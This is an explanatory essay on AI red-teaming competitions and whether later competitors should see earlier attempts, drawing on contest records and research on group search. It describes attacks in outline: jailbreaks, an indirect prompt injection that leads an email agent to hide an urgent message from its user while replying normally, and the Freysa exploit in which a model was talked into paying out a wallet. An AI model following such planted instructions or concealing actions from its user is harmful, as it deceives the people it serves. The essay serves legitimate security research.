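# Should attempts in AI red-teaming competitions be visible to later competitors?

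## What do current red-teaming competitions let competitors see?

Red teaming means attacking a system with its owner's consent, so that the owner learns of weaknesses before someone hostile uses them. An AI red-teaming competition opens this work to the public. The organiser gives people access to AI models through a web page, lists things the models should refuse to do, and pays those who get the models to do them. The targets are mostly large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. More and more of them are agents, which are language models with tools that let them read email, browse the web, run code or move money for a user.

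Competitors attack in two main ways. In a jailbreak, the competitor acts as the user and types something that gets the model to do what its rules forbid. In an indirect prompt injection, the competitor plants instructions in material that an agent will read while working for someone else. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a scenario in which a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails, and a marketing email in the inbox contains planted instructions. If the attack works, the agent marks a message about a critical deadline as read, leaves it out of the summary, and gives the user a reply that looks normal.

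Developers also test their models in-house. The case for contests is that people adapt, so a competitor who meets a refusal tries something else. Andy Zou of the security company Gray Swan made this argument in a talk, *Current State of AI Agent Security*, saying that the attacks in standard test sets do not adjust to the model under test, so a good score can give a false sense of security. NIST, the US standards agency, likewise values contests as a way to see how models hold up under adversarial pressure.

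AI developers and government institutes provide most of the money. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was the main sponsor of the large agent contest in spring 2025, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also contributed, according to Gray Swan (2025), which ran it. In return, the co-sponsoring labs received the attack dataset to build tests for their next models. Gray Swan runs most of the contests discussed in this section. By late 2026, its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* listed 19 public challenges since September 2024, with 8.5 million conversations, 147 models and more than $1 million in prizes.

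### Attempts, breaks and success rates

An attempt is one input or conversation that a competitor uses to try to break a model. Most attempts fail. A break is an attempt that the competition's judges accept as successful, and the attack success rate is the share of attempts that are breaks.

Whether an attack counts as a break depends on the judges' criteria as well as the model's behaviour. In the 2025 agent contest, AI judges gave a verdict within moments, and experts from UK AISI and its US counterpart heard appeals. Dziemian and colleagues used two automatic judges in their contest, the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena. A program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action. A language model scored the agent's visible reply from 0 to 10 on one to three criteria, which always included whether the reply concealed the attack. The attack succeeded only if the reply scored above 7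 on every criterion. Most scenarios used both judges, so if an agent took the harmful action but then told the user about it, the attack would usually count as a failure.

Success rates from two contests are only worth comparing if the organisers counted attempts the same way. After removing duplicates, Dziemian and colleagues had 271,588 chats, 67,634 submissions and 8,648 breaks. A chat is any try at a model, and a submission is a try that the competitor chose to send to the judges after seeing the agent's response. Dziemian and colleagues divide breaks by chats, which gives a success rate of about 3.2%. Dividing by submissions would give 12.8%. For the 2025 agent contest, Gray Swan also divided breaks by chats, and got rates from 1.47% for the most robust model to 6.49% for the least. Its newer tracker counts user messages as attempts, and a single chat can contain many of those. Zou,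 Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, give an average rate of 12.7% in one breakdown of the 2025 contest, while the raw totals (62,000 breaks in 1.8 million attempts) work out to about 3.4%. The two figures presumably rest on different counts or a different way of averaging.

Nearly all attempts in a red-teaming competition fail, however they are counted. Letting later competitors see only the successful breaks would therefore leave out most of what was tried.

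### What to show, to whom, and when

An organiser makes three separate choices about how open a contest is, and can be generous on one and strict on another, although people tend to describe the whole contest as open or closed.

What to show runs along a scale:

- **Rank.** Competitors see who is ahead and by how many points.
- **The fact of a break.** They learn that someone has got a particular model to do a particular forbidden thing.
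- **The technique family.** They learn the idea behind an attack, such as faking a message from the system's operator or imitating the model's own reasoning, without the wording. A technique family is a group of attacks that rest on the same idea, however differently they are worded.
- **The full text of breaks.** They can copy what worked.
- **The full text of everything, failures included.** They can also see what other people have already tried in vain.

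Scores-only visibility, which covers the top two steps, means competitors see rankings or results but not the attempts behind them. Full visibility means they can read the complete text and result of other people's attempts while the contest runs.

Leaderboard totals can help competitors decide whether to keep trying a difficult attack. In the 2025 agent contest, competitors scored once for each pairing of a model and a forbidden behaviour that they broke. With 22 models and 44 behaviours, the maximum score was 968, and the top five competitors all finished on 924. Zou and colleagues describe the leaderboards as real-time. A competitor stuck on one pairing could conclude from totals like these that it was very probably breakable, but would not learn how to break it.

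At the other end, 1.7 million failed attempts are too many for anyone to read, but a competitor with an AI assistant could sort and summarise them. Gray Swan now lets people use AI tools to craft attacks in its weekly contest. Showing the failures would therefore help competitors more today than it would have a few years ago, at least those who have such tools and know how to use them.

Competitions can make attempts visible to some people and not others. In team competitions, teammates share everything with each other but may share nothing with rival teams. Sponsors can also see attempts that competitors can't. After the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, Gray Swan gave each participating lab the attacks on that lab's own models and on open-weight models (those whose files anyone can download). UK AISI and its US counterpart, now called CAISI, got the full data. The public got the testing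 software and 95 attacks that had worked on one open-weight model and on none of the closed models.

Organisers have most often controlled what competitors see by choosing when to publish attempts. They can publish attempts as they come in, hold them for a few days, release them between stages, or wait until the contest is over. If they wait until the end, competitors see at most scores during the contest. Attempts published afterwards may still inform people in the next contest, and Gray Swan now runs its contests close together.

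The design of an organiser's website determines what it displays, but what competitors tell each other depends on the rules and on how many people follow them.

### The Gray Swan contests

Gray Swan counted 631 participants in its first competition, held in September and October 2024. They attacked 25 models for $40,000 in prizes. The agent contest that followed ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025, offered $171,800 and attracted almost 2,000 people. New behaviours and models were released in four waves so that people who joined late still had new targets.

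The page for Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge* lists an official rule called "No Sharing Breaks", which tells competitors to keep their submissions to themselves for 30 days once "the event" is over. During the contest, competitors therefore had leaderboards and their own results, but were not allowed to share the text of submissions with rivals. This is the clearest case of scores-only visibility among the large contests here.

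The rule does not make clear what it covers. Its heading refers to breaks, but its text refers to submissions, which the rules do not define. Gray Swan's researchers later used the word to include failed submissions but not chats that were never sent to the judges, and on that reading the text covers more than the heading. The rules also do not mention hints, general ideas or technique families. A competitor who told a friend "that model falls for fake paperwork" would not have shared a submission, and might reasonably have thought the rule did not apply. Gray Swan warned that competitors could be disqualified for trying to identify the anonymous models, but stated no penalty for sharing.

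Those rules also don't mention chat servers, where such talk would happen. Gray Swan runs an official server on Discord, a group-chat service, and points Arena users to it for updates and community interaction. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reports that about 15,000 people had joined the server at the original Arena's height and that the number has not fallen since. In a blog post, *Gray Swan AI*, a competitor who came 31st in a Gray Swan championship recalls people on Discord sharing tips and troubleshooting help, and supporting one another, while racing to win.

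That is one person's recollection, and "tips" could mean anything from a promising line of attack to a way around a frozen web page. It is not evidence that anyone broke a rule, but it makes it hard to treat these contests as a clear example of people working in isolation. The full text of attempts probably stayed mostly private. Competitors may well have shared general types of attack, though nobody has published a measure of how much.

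The thirty-day rule also appears in other Gray Swan contests. *Proving Ground*, a weekly series with a global leaderboard, repeats it almost word for word. It is harder to apply there because new behaviours come out every Wednesday, past challenges stay open to latecomers, and the rules do not specify whether "the event" is one week's release or the whole series. The *DEF CON 33* arena, a small contest tied to the hacker conference, with four prizes of $250, had a version too. It barred competitors from sharing successful jailbreaks, but not failed attempts, until at least 30 days after the contest closed.

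So the rule looks like a house custom, but we can't assume that it governed every contest on the platform. The first round of the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, in late 2025, lasted three weeks, offered $40,000 and drew 464 participants, who attacked 13 models. Dziemian and colleagues describe the interface in some detail, including the live feedback, the conversation into which the attack would go and the exact harmful action to aim for, but they don't say whether competitors could see one another's attempts. They caution that participants "could observe successful strategies on one model and adapt them for others". That fits competitors reusing their own attacks across models, so it does not establish that anyone could see a rival's attempts.

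In that round, the organisers hid the models' identities and gave each participant a different random set of names for them, to stop everyone from concentrating on whichever model came first in the list. This would also have made pooling knowledge harder, whatever the sharing rule was, because two competitors comparing notes would not have known whether they were talking about the same model. In the 2025 agent contest, by contrast, Gray Swan's results show a single code name for each model, such as Polaris for a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

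The Arena has since become a regular event. *Beam Model Technical Report* (Reflection Team, 2026), which describes the first model from Reflection AI, a developer of open-weight models, lists rounds in the last quarter of 2025, the first quarter of 2026, and then April, June, July and August. If the thirty-day rule also held in those rounds, competitors would have been free to share attacks from June at some point in the summer, while later rounds were running or about to start. The scenarios change from round to round, so an old attack would not necessarily fit a new one. Still, thirty days is a fairly short embargo for a monthly contest, and the later competitors who benefit from an earlier attempt may be those in the next month's round.

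On 20 October 2026 Gray Swan relaunched its platform together with its largest contest so far, IPI Black (IPI stands for indirect prompt injection). Kahn reports $300,000 in prizes from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI, with new scenarios each week until 2 November. The Reflection Team describe it as a three-week public bug bounty (a scheme that pays outsiders for reporting flaws) against production agent harnesses, the software that surrounds a model when customers use it. Neither Kahn nor the Reflection Team says what competitors could see or share. Allowing sharing during such a contest needs more care than usual, because an attack that works on real agent software may also work outside the contest.

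Gray Swan also runs private arenas for AI labs, sometimes with models whose safeguards are off. Participants must pass vetting and sign non-disclosure agreements. These agreements restrict what participants tell outsiders, but they need not prevent participants from seeing each other's work. An organiser could in principle show every attempt to all participants and no one else.

### Contests by other organisers

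Microsoft's LLMail-Inject ran from December 2024 to February 2025 as one of four official competitions of the IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning (SaTML). Participants sent emails containing hidden instructions to a simulated email assistant protected by specific defences. The competition aimed to improve those defences and make the attacks better known, according to Microsoft's *Announcing the winners of the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge (LLMail-Inject)* (2025). Microsoft ranked teams by total score, with more points for harder levels, and broke ties among the top four by speed. Teammates could therefore share ideas freely with each other. Afterwards Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2025), in *LLMail-Inject*, turned the entries into a public dataset of about 208,000 distinct attacks from 839 participants.

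Other academic and community contests have also published competitors' attempts afterwards, or planned to. At SaTML's capture-the-flag competition in 2024, teams first wrote defences to keep a language model from revealing a secret, then tried to extract the secrets protected by other teams' defences. The organisers released more than 137,000 attack conversations. The first HackAPrompt, in 2023, produced a public collection of over 600,000 prompts, and its organisers ran HackAPrompt 2.0 in 2025. LMSYS (2024), a research group known for ranking chatbots by public vote, launched a jailbreaking game called RedTeam Arena. It put the game's code online from the start and planned to release the data after a short disclosure delay. Publication after a contest is useful to researchers and defenders, but it does not show what competitors saw during the contest.

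From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to get past its "constitutional classifiers", separate models that screen what goes into a chatbot and what comes out. Everyone faced the same eight forbidden questions, so a successful attack would have been very easy to copy. Anthropic counted 339 participants and more than 300,000 messages. Four people got through all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak (a single approach that works on every question), and the winners shared $55,000. Anthropic's summary of the results describes how far participants got but gives no indication of whether they could see each other's attempts.

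OpenAI's contest of August 2025 had the largest prize fund of any competition here, $500,000. The target was gpt-oss-20b, a model that OpenAI had just released for anyone to download. Unusually, competitors could run the target on their own machines, so most attempts never reached OpenAI. Each entrant submitted a written report of up to five problems on Kaggle, a website that hosts data-science competitions. Full visibility in the strict sense was impossible because OpenAI could not see the failed attempts.

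Kaggle's standard competition rules have long forbidden teams to share code or data privately with other teams, but they allow teams to post material publicly on the site, where every competitor can read it. Gray Swan, by contrast, asks competitors to keep their submissions to themselves. Kaggle competitors who post give up an advantage, so how much becomes visible depends on what they gain from posting.

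In the table below, "not established" means that no conclusion either way is safe. It should not be read as "secret".

| Contest | Dates | Prize money | Participants | What rivals could see during the contest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan's first competition | September–October 2024 | $40,000 | 631 | Not established; one competitor in a Gray Swan championship recalls tips passing on Discord |
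| Freysa | November 2024 | About $47,000, mostly from players' fees | 195 | Full text of every message and reply, at once |
| LLMail-Inject | December 2024–February 2025 | $10,000 | 839 | Sharing within teams; between teams not established |
| Anthropic's classifier challenge | 3–10 February 2025 | $55,000 | 339 | Not established |
| Gray Swan and UK AISI agent challenge | 8 March–6 April 2025 | $171,800 | Almost 2,000 | Leaderboards; submissions private until 30 days after the end |
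| OpenAI's gpt-oss contest on Kaggle | August 2025 | $500,000 | Not given | Whatever competitors chose to post publicly, under Kaggle's standard rules |
| Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, first round | Late 2025, three weeks | $40,000 | 464 | Not established |
| Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, repeats | Early 2026, then April, June, July and August | Not given | Not given | Not established |
| IPI Black | From 20 October 2026, three weeks | $300,000 | Not given | Not established |

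### Freysa, the open case

Freysa, a game with no lab or government institute behind it, is the nearest thing to a red-teaming competition with full visibility. Its developers gave a language model control of a cryptocurrency wallet and instructed it never to hand over the money. Anyone could pay to send it a message trying to persuade it to do so. Most of each fee went into the wallet, so each failed attempt increased the prize. The fee started at around ten dollars and rose with each message, reaching several hundred by the end.

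The game's website showed the full text of every message and the model's reply, including failed attempts, to anyone, immediately. A newcomer could therefore read all the earlier attempts before deciding whether to pay. Freysa's design was the most open option on all three choices.

In November 2024, 195 players sent 482 messages. The first 481 failed, but the last got the model to treat its tool for paying out money as a tool for accepting it, and the model released the entire pot, about $47,000, to the sender.

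The winner could have studied the 481 failed attempts that came before, and may have learned from them. But the pot and the fee were both growing, and that alone could explain better attempts towards the end, because there was more to win and a careless message had become expensive. Players could also read messages for free, so a sensible one would have let other people go first. Freysa ran this game only once, with no parallel version in which players could not see each other's messages, so we can't tell from its single success whether a closed game would have lasted for 50 messages or 5,000.

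Popular accounts of the game establish that players could read the earlier messages, but not whether the model also received them as part of one long shared conversation. If it did, the players were not all attacking the same target, because a language model responds to everything in its context. Hundreds of its own refusals might make the model more likely to refuse again, or it might adopt a premise that an earlier player had slipped in. The last message could then have succeeded partly because earlier messages had changed the model's behavior, rather than because the winner had learned from them.

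The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena did not have this problem. Every attack went into a fixed, prepared conversation that contained no one else's attempts, and the agent had one turn to respond. An organiser who wanted to learn how visibility affects competitors would need to combine the two designs by displaying attempts publicly, as Freysa did, and giving the model a fresh conversation for each one.

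## Why might seeing earlier attempts speed discovery, and why might it narrow the search?

If an organiser displayed every attempt, competitors could finish an attack that nearly works or copy one that already works. Finishing someone else's attack is an example of a spillover, a gain one competitor gets from another's work, and it should bring some breaks sooner. Copying a working attack raises the copier's score, but the organiser learns little because it already has that attack. If enough competitors copy, or follow others' approaches instead of their own ideas (herding), they may miss weaknesses they would have found separately.

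Simple arithmetic is enough to see how large each effect could be, and what it depends on.

### Finishing someone else's attack

Many attacks need several rounds of adjustment before they work. Suppose an attack needs five successive improvements, and each try has a 10% chance of finding the next one. Ten competitors have ten tries each.

A competitor who can't see earlier attempts makes an average of one improvement in ten tries but needs five to complete the attack. The probability of making at least five is about 0.16%, so the probability that at least one of the ten competitors completes the attack is 1 − (1 − 0.0016)^10, or about 1.6%.

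If everyone instead starts from the best attempt so far, an improvement by any competitor counts for all of them. Their 100 combined tries produce ten improvements on average, twice the five that the attack needs, and the probability of at least five is about 98%.

The blind competitors also make about ten improvements between them. On average, though, six or seven of those are the same first step, which different people have each worked out alone. How much this duplication costs depends on how many steps the attack has:

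| Improvements needed | Chance of completing the attack, working blind | Chance when everyone starts from the best attempt so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 2 | 95% | Over 99.9% |
| 3 | 52% | 99.8% |
| 4 | 12% | 99.2% |
| 5 | 1.6% | 97.6% |

Seeing other people's attempts matters for attacks that are too long for one person to finish in the time available, but it adds nothing if one lucky try can break the model.

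The 98% chance of success applies when competitors take turns, each seeing the latest attempt before trying. If all ten try at once and see the results only after each round, several may find the same improvement, and the group advances by at most one step per round. The chance of success is then still about 91%, so the timing isn't critical.

A more doubtful assumption is that competitors can recognise progress. A judge who only accepts or rejects attacks would reject both a hopeless attack and one that is a single step short of working. Competitors would have to tell the two apart from the model's reply, which might comply with part of the request before refusing. A judge's score from 0 to 10, like the one in the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, could also help if the organiser displayed it.

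In this example, every attempt before the fifth improvement fails. If the organiser published only breaks, competitors would get no help with this attack until someone had finished it. They could then adapt it to other models or other forbidden behaviours, but the jump from 1.6% to 98% comes entirely from sharing failed attempts.

### Copying and coverage

Organisers also want coverage, which is the share of a system's distinct weaknesses that a competition finds. If a single attempt finds a particular weakness with probability p, then n independent attempts all miss it with probability (1 − p)^n. They find it at least once with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. The expected number of weaknesses found is the sum of this over all the weaknesses:

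Expected number found = Σ [1 − (1 − p)^n]

If a model has 20 weaknesses and every attempt finds one of them, with equal chances for each, then the probability p that an attempt finds a particular weakness is 0.05. On average, 100 independent attempts would find 20 × (1 − 0.95^100), or about 19.9, of the 20 weaknesses.

Now suppose that one weakness is already public and competitors use 80 of their 100 attempts to copy it, leaving 20 to search for others. Each of the other 19 weaknesses turns up with probability 1 − 0.95^20, about 64%, so the expected total is 1 + 19 × 0.64, or about 13.2. The competitors make as many breaks as before but find a third fewer weaknesses, a drop that an organiser who counted only breaks would miss.

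Most real attempts fail, but this changes the number of attempts needed more than it changes the comparison. At a 3% success rate, competitors would need roughly 3,300 attempts to achieve what 100 achieve here.

The number of people who still search matters more than the proportion who copy. With 1,000 attempts instead of 100, and 80% of them still copying, the remaining 200 would almost certainly find all 20 weaknesses. But this assumes that the weaknesses are equally easy to find, and they surely aren't, so the example doesn't settle the matter even for contests with a million attempts or more.

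Suppose instead that ten weaknesses are easy, with a 9% chance each of being found per attempt, and ten are hard, with a 1% chance each. One hundred independent attempts find, on average, practically all the easy ones and 6.3 of the hard ones. If 80 of them instead copy an attack on a known easy weakness, the expected totals fall to 8.6 easy and 1.8 hard. Most of the weaknesses missed because of copying are therefore hard ones, which the developer's own testers are also likely to miss.

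All this assumes that competitors want to copy. If the organiser paid only for new weaknesses, competitors could use a public list of old ones to avoid duplicates. In the example with 20 equal weaknesses, competitors who avoided everything on the list would find all 20 in 20 attempts, while those who couldn't see it would need about 100. Visible attempts can therefore widen the search as well as narrow it, depending partly on what a duplicate earns. In Gray Swan's 2025 agent contest, the top five competitors tied, so a break evidently kept its value after other people had made it. If competitors had been able to read one another's attempts, a copy would have earned as much as an original.

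### Following a crowd that has seen no results

Competitors can converge on the same approaches even when nobody has yet succeeded. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change in Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) describes how people who see what others chose before them can reach a point where it is rational for each to make the same choice, whatever their own information suggests.

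Suppose competitors choose in turn between two lines of attack, only one of which works. Each has a private hint, perhaps from experience with a similar model, that is right 70% of the time. They can see earlier competitors' choices, but not their hints or results.

The first competitor follows their hint. The second makes the same choice if their own hint agrees with it, and tosses a coin if it doesn't, because the evidence is then evenly balanced. Once two people in a row have made the same choice, the third should follow them even against their own hint, because two matching choices are stronger evidence than one hint. From then on nobody's choice reveals anything about their hint, so every later competitor knows no more than the third did.

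The second competitor follows the first onto the right line if their own hint is right, or if it is wrong and they win the coin toss, which gives a probability of 0.85. Both therefore choose the right line with probability 0.7 × 0.85, or 0.595, and both choose the wrong line with probability 0.3 × 0.65, or 0.195. Otherwise they split, and the next pair starts under the same conditions. The share of sequences that settle on the wrong line is 0.195 / (0.195 + 0.595), about a quarter. It would be about 16% if people trusted their own hints instead of tossing a coin when the two conflict. A majority vote among 100 people with equally accurate hints would almost never be wrong, so the group has enough information to choose correctly, but after the first few choices people's decisions no longer reveal their hints.

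In a cascade, people infer that a line of attack is good because it is popular, and they can all be wrong. A competitor who copies an attack that the judges have accepted has seen it work, so copying it isn't a mistake. But it still narrows the search, because the competitor would otherwise have looked for other weaknesses.

The risk of a cascade depends on whether competitors see each other's results or only their choice of technique. Bikhchandani and colleagues argue that cascades also explain why mass behaviour is fragile: the crowd's choice rests on very little evidence, so a little new evidence can reverse it. One published success with a neglected technique would be enough. Showing results thus protects competitors against cascades, but also makes it easier for them to copy. Publishing how many people were using each technique family, but not how well they were doing, would create the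 conditions for a cascade and give competitors nothing to build on.

### What visible failures add

When nobody has broken a model, competitors can see only failed attempts, but these still help them avoid repeating work. Suppose there are 50 plausible ideas, one of which works, and ten competitors each have time to try five. If they choose blindly, each has a 10% chance of trying the right idea, and the chance that at least one of them finds it is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. On average, they try only about 33 different ideas, and the other 17 tries are repeats. If they can see which ideas have failed and avoid them, they can cover all 50 and are certain to find the one that works.

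Competitors have little reason to share their failed attempts. Akcigit and Liu (2016), in *The Role of Information in Innovation and Competition*, study the same problem among firms. A firm gains when its rivals work in the wrong direction, so it keeps its dead ends secret. In a model with two firms and two lines of research, they show that firms waste time and money repeating each other's dead ends and also give up on the riskier line too early.

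Competitors who post voluntarily, as on Kaggle, should therefore share too few of their failed attempts, even if they are willing to show off what worked. An organiser who displays every attempt automatically does not have to rely on competitors to share them.

The calculation assumes that one failure rules out an idea. This is often false of language models, which can respond differently to the same input and can refuse one wording but accept another. If the right idea works only one time in ten, blind competitors succeed 9.6% of the time and competitors who cross off each idea after one failure succeed 10% of the time, so seeing earlier failures barely helps. Competitors who trust the list would also have no reason to retry the right idea after it fails. A record of failures is more useful if it includes the wording and the model's reply, because readers can then judge whether the problem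 was the idea or only its wording.

### Why experiments on groups disagree

Researchers on group problem-solving have studied for nearly two decades whether people should see everyone's solutions or only those of a few neighbours. They call a communication network efficient if information crosses it quickly. The most efficient is a fully connected network, in which each person sees everyone else's solutions. This most closely matches a red-teaming competition in which all attempts are visible.

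Lazer and Friedman's 2007 simulation is the best-known case for keeping people partly apart. Simulated problem-solvers, or agents, search a "rugged landscape" with many small peaks, in which each location is a solution and its height is the solution's quality. Agents who climb one step at a time tend to get stuck on a small peak, where any single change makes their solution worse, even though a much higher peak exists elsewhere. Agents can also jump by copying the best solution they can see. According to *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance* (Barkoczi and Galesic, 2016), agents in the simulation who were linked only to their neighbours did better in the long run than agents in a fully connected network. With full connections, everyone quickly jumps to the best early solution and then climbs the same small peak.

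Mason and Watts (2012), in *Collaborative learning in networks*, tested people and got the opposite result. They ran 256 web-based experiments, each with a group of 16 people solving a complex problem. Groups that shared solutions did better than people working independently, and efficient networks did better than inefficient ones, even though Mason and Watts had chosen a problem thought to favour inefficient networks.

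Barkoczi and Galesic traced the disagreement to how people copy. They simulated 100 agents on ten different networks and gave them one of two rules. Each agent looked at three contacts and considered either the best solution among them or the most common one, depending on the rule. It switched only if that solution beat its own, and otherwise tried a small change by itself.

Barkoczi and Galesic found that slower networks did better when agents copied the best solution, as in Lazer and Friedman's simulation, but faster networks did better when agents copied the most common one, as in Mason and Watts's experiment. When agents copy the most common solution, a good one that only a single contact holds doesn't spread at once, so agents explore for longer, and a fast network then helps spread the better discoveries. Barkoczi and Galesic also note that Mason and Watts's participants were disproportionately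 likely to copy a solution when two or three of their three contacts had it. They don't know exactly what strategies those participants used, so copying strategy is a plausible but unproven explanation for why the two studies differed.

It does fit a later experiment in which people could copy only better solutions. Brackbill and Centola (2020), in *Impact of network structure on collective learning*, recruited 180 people with statistical training for eight pairs of small data-science competitions. Participants had 15 one-minute rounds to choose which variables belonged in a predictive model. In each round they could add or remove one variable, or copy a solution. One group in each pair was fully connected, but its members saw only the group's top four solutions. In the other group, each person saw the solutions of four neighbours, so the amount of information was equal.

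After the first round, the average solution in the fully connected groups was 69% better, because 64% of people had immediately copied the leader. By the end, the less connected group in each of the eight pairs had the better top solution, by 20% on average, and the less connected groups had found 36% more distinct solutions. Both kinds of group explored equally often, but people in the fully connected groups were exploring from the same place, so their efforts overlapped.

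The eight wins are not fully independent, because Brackbill and Centola used only three underlying data sets, and five of the pairs worked on the same sales data with the columns shuffled. The software also let people copy a neighbour only when the neighbour's solution was better, and it undid any change that made their own solution worse. This pushed people towards quick improvement, whereas a red-teamer can pursue an approach that looks worse for a while.

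What people share may matter as much as how they copy. In a newer simulation, *Copy or collaborate?*, Akçakır, Lang and Lamberson (2025) gave 16 agents different skills, so each could see different next steps from the same position. On complex problems, agents who only copied had a higher average result than agents working alone, but their best solution was worse. Agents who collaborated, by asking their contacts what they would try next from the same position, beat both. Connecting every agent to all the others hurt groups that mostly copied and helped groups that mostly collaborated.

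Competitors who can see earlier attempts in a red-teaming contest can copy a successful attack to collect the points, or read a failed one and notice a next step that its author missed. The contest's layout probably affects which they do more. A leaderboard and a judge's verdict direct attention to what has succeeded, as in Brackbill and Centola's experiment but not Mason and Watts's. This suggests that full visibility would bring an early lead and then a loss of search diversity, meaning the number of different approaches people try and how evenly they spread their effort over them. This is an inference from other tasks, though, and red-teamers may copy differently.

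Most of these studies also measure the group's best or average solution rather than coverage, and treat it as a success when everybody ends up on the highest peak. An organiser looking for weaknesses wants to know about all the peaks. *Propagation of innovations in networked groups* (Mason, Jones and Goldstone, 2008) provides some evidence about coverage. Participants guessed numbers and saw their neighbours' guesses and scores. People in a group tended to converge on similar answers even when an equally good alternative existed. This is harmless for a group that needs one answer, but in a red-teaming contest the alternative would be a weakness that remained unfixed.

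Sharing may also affect facts and ideas differently. In *Facts and Figuring*, Shore, Bernstein and Lazer (2015) varied how members of 16-person groups were linked and found that dense clustering led people to gather more diverse information but propose less diverse theories about it. A red-teaming contest needs both facts about how a model reacts and new ideas for attacking it, so showing earlier attempts could help competitors gather facts but reduce the range of ideas they try.

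### The streetlight effect

These networks change how fast solutions spread. *The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration* (Hoelzemann, Manso and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens when everyone learns the value of one option before they start. The name comes from the story of someone who looks for lost keys under a streetlight because the light is better there.

One of their examples has five people and five projects. Each project is worth 0 with probability 70%, 6 with probability 10%, and 15 with probability 20%. Everyone picks a project, learns what all the chosen projects were worth, and picks again. Several people can pick the same project, and each receives its full value.

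If people start with no information, they spread out over all five projects. Each person earns 3.6 on average in the first period, and then everyone moves to the best project found. There is a 67% chance that at least one project is worth 15, and each person's expected total is 14.6.

If a project worth 6 is instead revealed at the start, anyone who explores gives up an average of 2.4 in the first period, the difference between 6 and 3.6. In return, they have a 20% chance of finding a project worth 9 more in the second period, an average gain of 1.8. Since this is less than the loss, nobody explores, each person earns 12, and the group never finds a 15. Yet all five would benefit from a discovery, so one person's exploration would gain the group an average of 9, against that person's first-period loss of 2.4. True and relevant information has left everyone worse off, because each person would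 rather someone else explored.

*Experimentation in Networks* (Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn, 2022) models people who learn from the experiments of others they are linked to. In the model, people experiment less when they can learn from others, so total information falls as the network gets denser. The people themselves do best with an intermediate number of links. Competitors might therefore prefer more openness than an organiser who wants as much information as possible.

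Hoelzemann and colleagues tested their prediction online in December 2024 with 180 participants, mostly students, who played 720 rounds in groups of five. Players searched five mountains for gems. Each mountain had a 60% chance of hiding a low-value gem, a 20% chance of a medium-value one and a 20% chance of a high-value one. In some rounds players started with no information, and in others the experimenters revealed one gem.

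Revealing a medium gem, the equivalent of a moderately successful contest attempt, cut group earnings by about 5%. It narrowed the search, reducing the share of unknown mountains that players explored by 38.6 percentage points, and made groups 56% less likely to find a high-value gem when there was one. Revealing a low gem, the equivalent of a failed attempt, had no significant effect.

The effect depended on what followers could earn. In the main version, all five players could take the same gem at full value. When a gem became worthless if more than three players chose it, revealing a medium gem no longer reduced earnings. It still reduced exploration by about 20 points and discoveries of high-value gems by 24.5 points, although the evidence for the last figure was weaker. The effect disappeared when only one player could profit from each gem. A contest resembles the main version if it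 pays everyone for the same break, and the one-player version if it pays only the first person to find it.

Hoelzemann and colleagues found a similar pattern in medical research, using records of the search for disease genes from 1980 to 2019. Diseases for which scientists had found a promising but second-rate gene before 2000 were 16 percentage points less likely to have a major genetic breakthrough afterwards than diseases whose early candidates had all looked weak. For example, a moderate link between one gene and Tangier disease, a rare cholesterol disorder, attracted scientists' attention in 1982, and they didn't identify the gene responsible until 1999. Because diseases differ in many ways that could affect this comparison, the team also used the overlap between human and mouse genes, which makes some genes cheaper to study early on for reasons unrelated to their promise. The result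 held.

The gem game and the five-project example both leave out the chance to improve on an earlier find. A player who knows where the medium gem is can take it but can't turn it into a better one, whereas a red-teamer may be able to turn a moderate success into a serious attack. The experiment therefore measures the drawbacks of visibility with most of the benefit removed. Brackbill and Centola's participants could improve on what they copied, but they worked for only about 20 minutes and for at most $10. An earlier experiment on the programming site TopCoder was more realistic. Researchers ran a longer contest there, both with and without open entries.

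## What happened when one contest was run with and without open entries?

Boudreau and Lakhani (2015), in *"Open" disclosure of innovations, incentives and follow-on reuse*, describe a two-week programming contest they ran on TopCoder, in which three separate groups worked on the same problem at the same time. Members of one group could read each other's code from the first day, members of another only in the second week, and members of the third only after the contest ended.

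The problem came from Harvard Medical School. Immune cells assemble their antibody genes from short segments, one from each of three sets, and add, lose or change some letters along the way. Competitors had to write a program that took 100,000 assembled sequences and worked out which three segments each had come from. The score combined accuracy and speed. Lakhani, Boudreau, Loh and colleagues (2013), in *Prize-based contests can provide solutions to computational biology problems*, explain that they removed all the biology from the problem statement, leaving a puzzle about strings of letters that any good programmer could attempt. Thirty competitors wrote programs that were more accurate than MegaBLAST, a standard tool, and the fastest programs ran nearly 1,000 times faster.

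A total of 733 people from 69 countries signed up, slightly under half of them professionals and the rest students. Boudreau and Lakhani ranked them by TopCoder skill rating, split the ranking into consecutive sets of three, and randomly assigned one person from each set to each group. This produced three groups of about 244 people, with similar skill levels across the groups. Competitors knew their own group's rules but did not know that other groups had different ones.

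In the open group, the website listed every submission immediately, with its author and score, and anyone in the group could read the full code. In the closed group, competitors saw scores and rankings but no code, and they could be disqualified for discussing the problem with a rival outside the website. The mixed group followed the closed rules for the first week. In the second week, its members could read all the first week's code and any new submissions.

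TopCoder insisted on showing scores to everyone, so competitors in the closed group could see each other's scores but not each other's entries, much like competitors in the 2025 agent contest. The experiment therefore had no completely secret group, and compares full visibility with visibility of scores alone.

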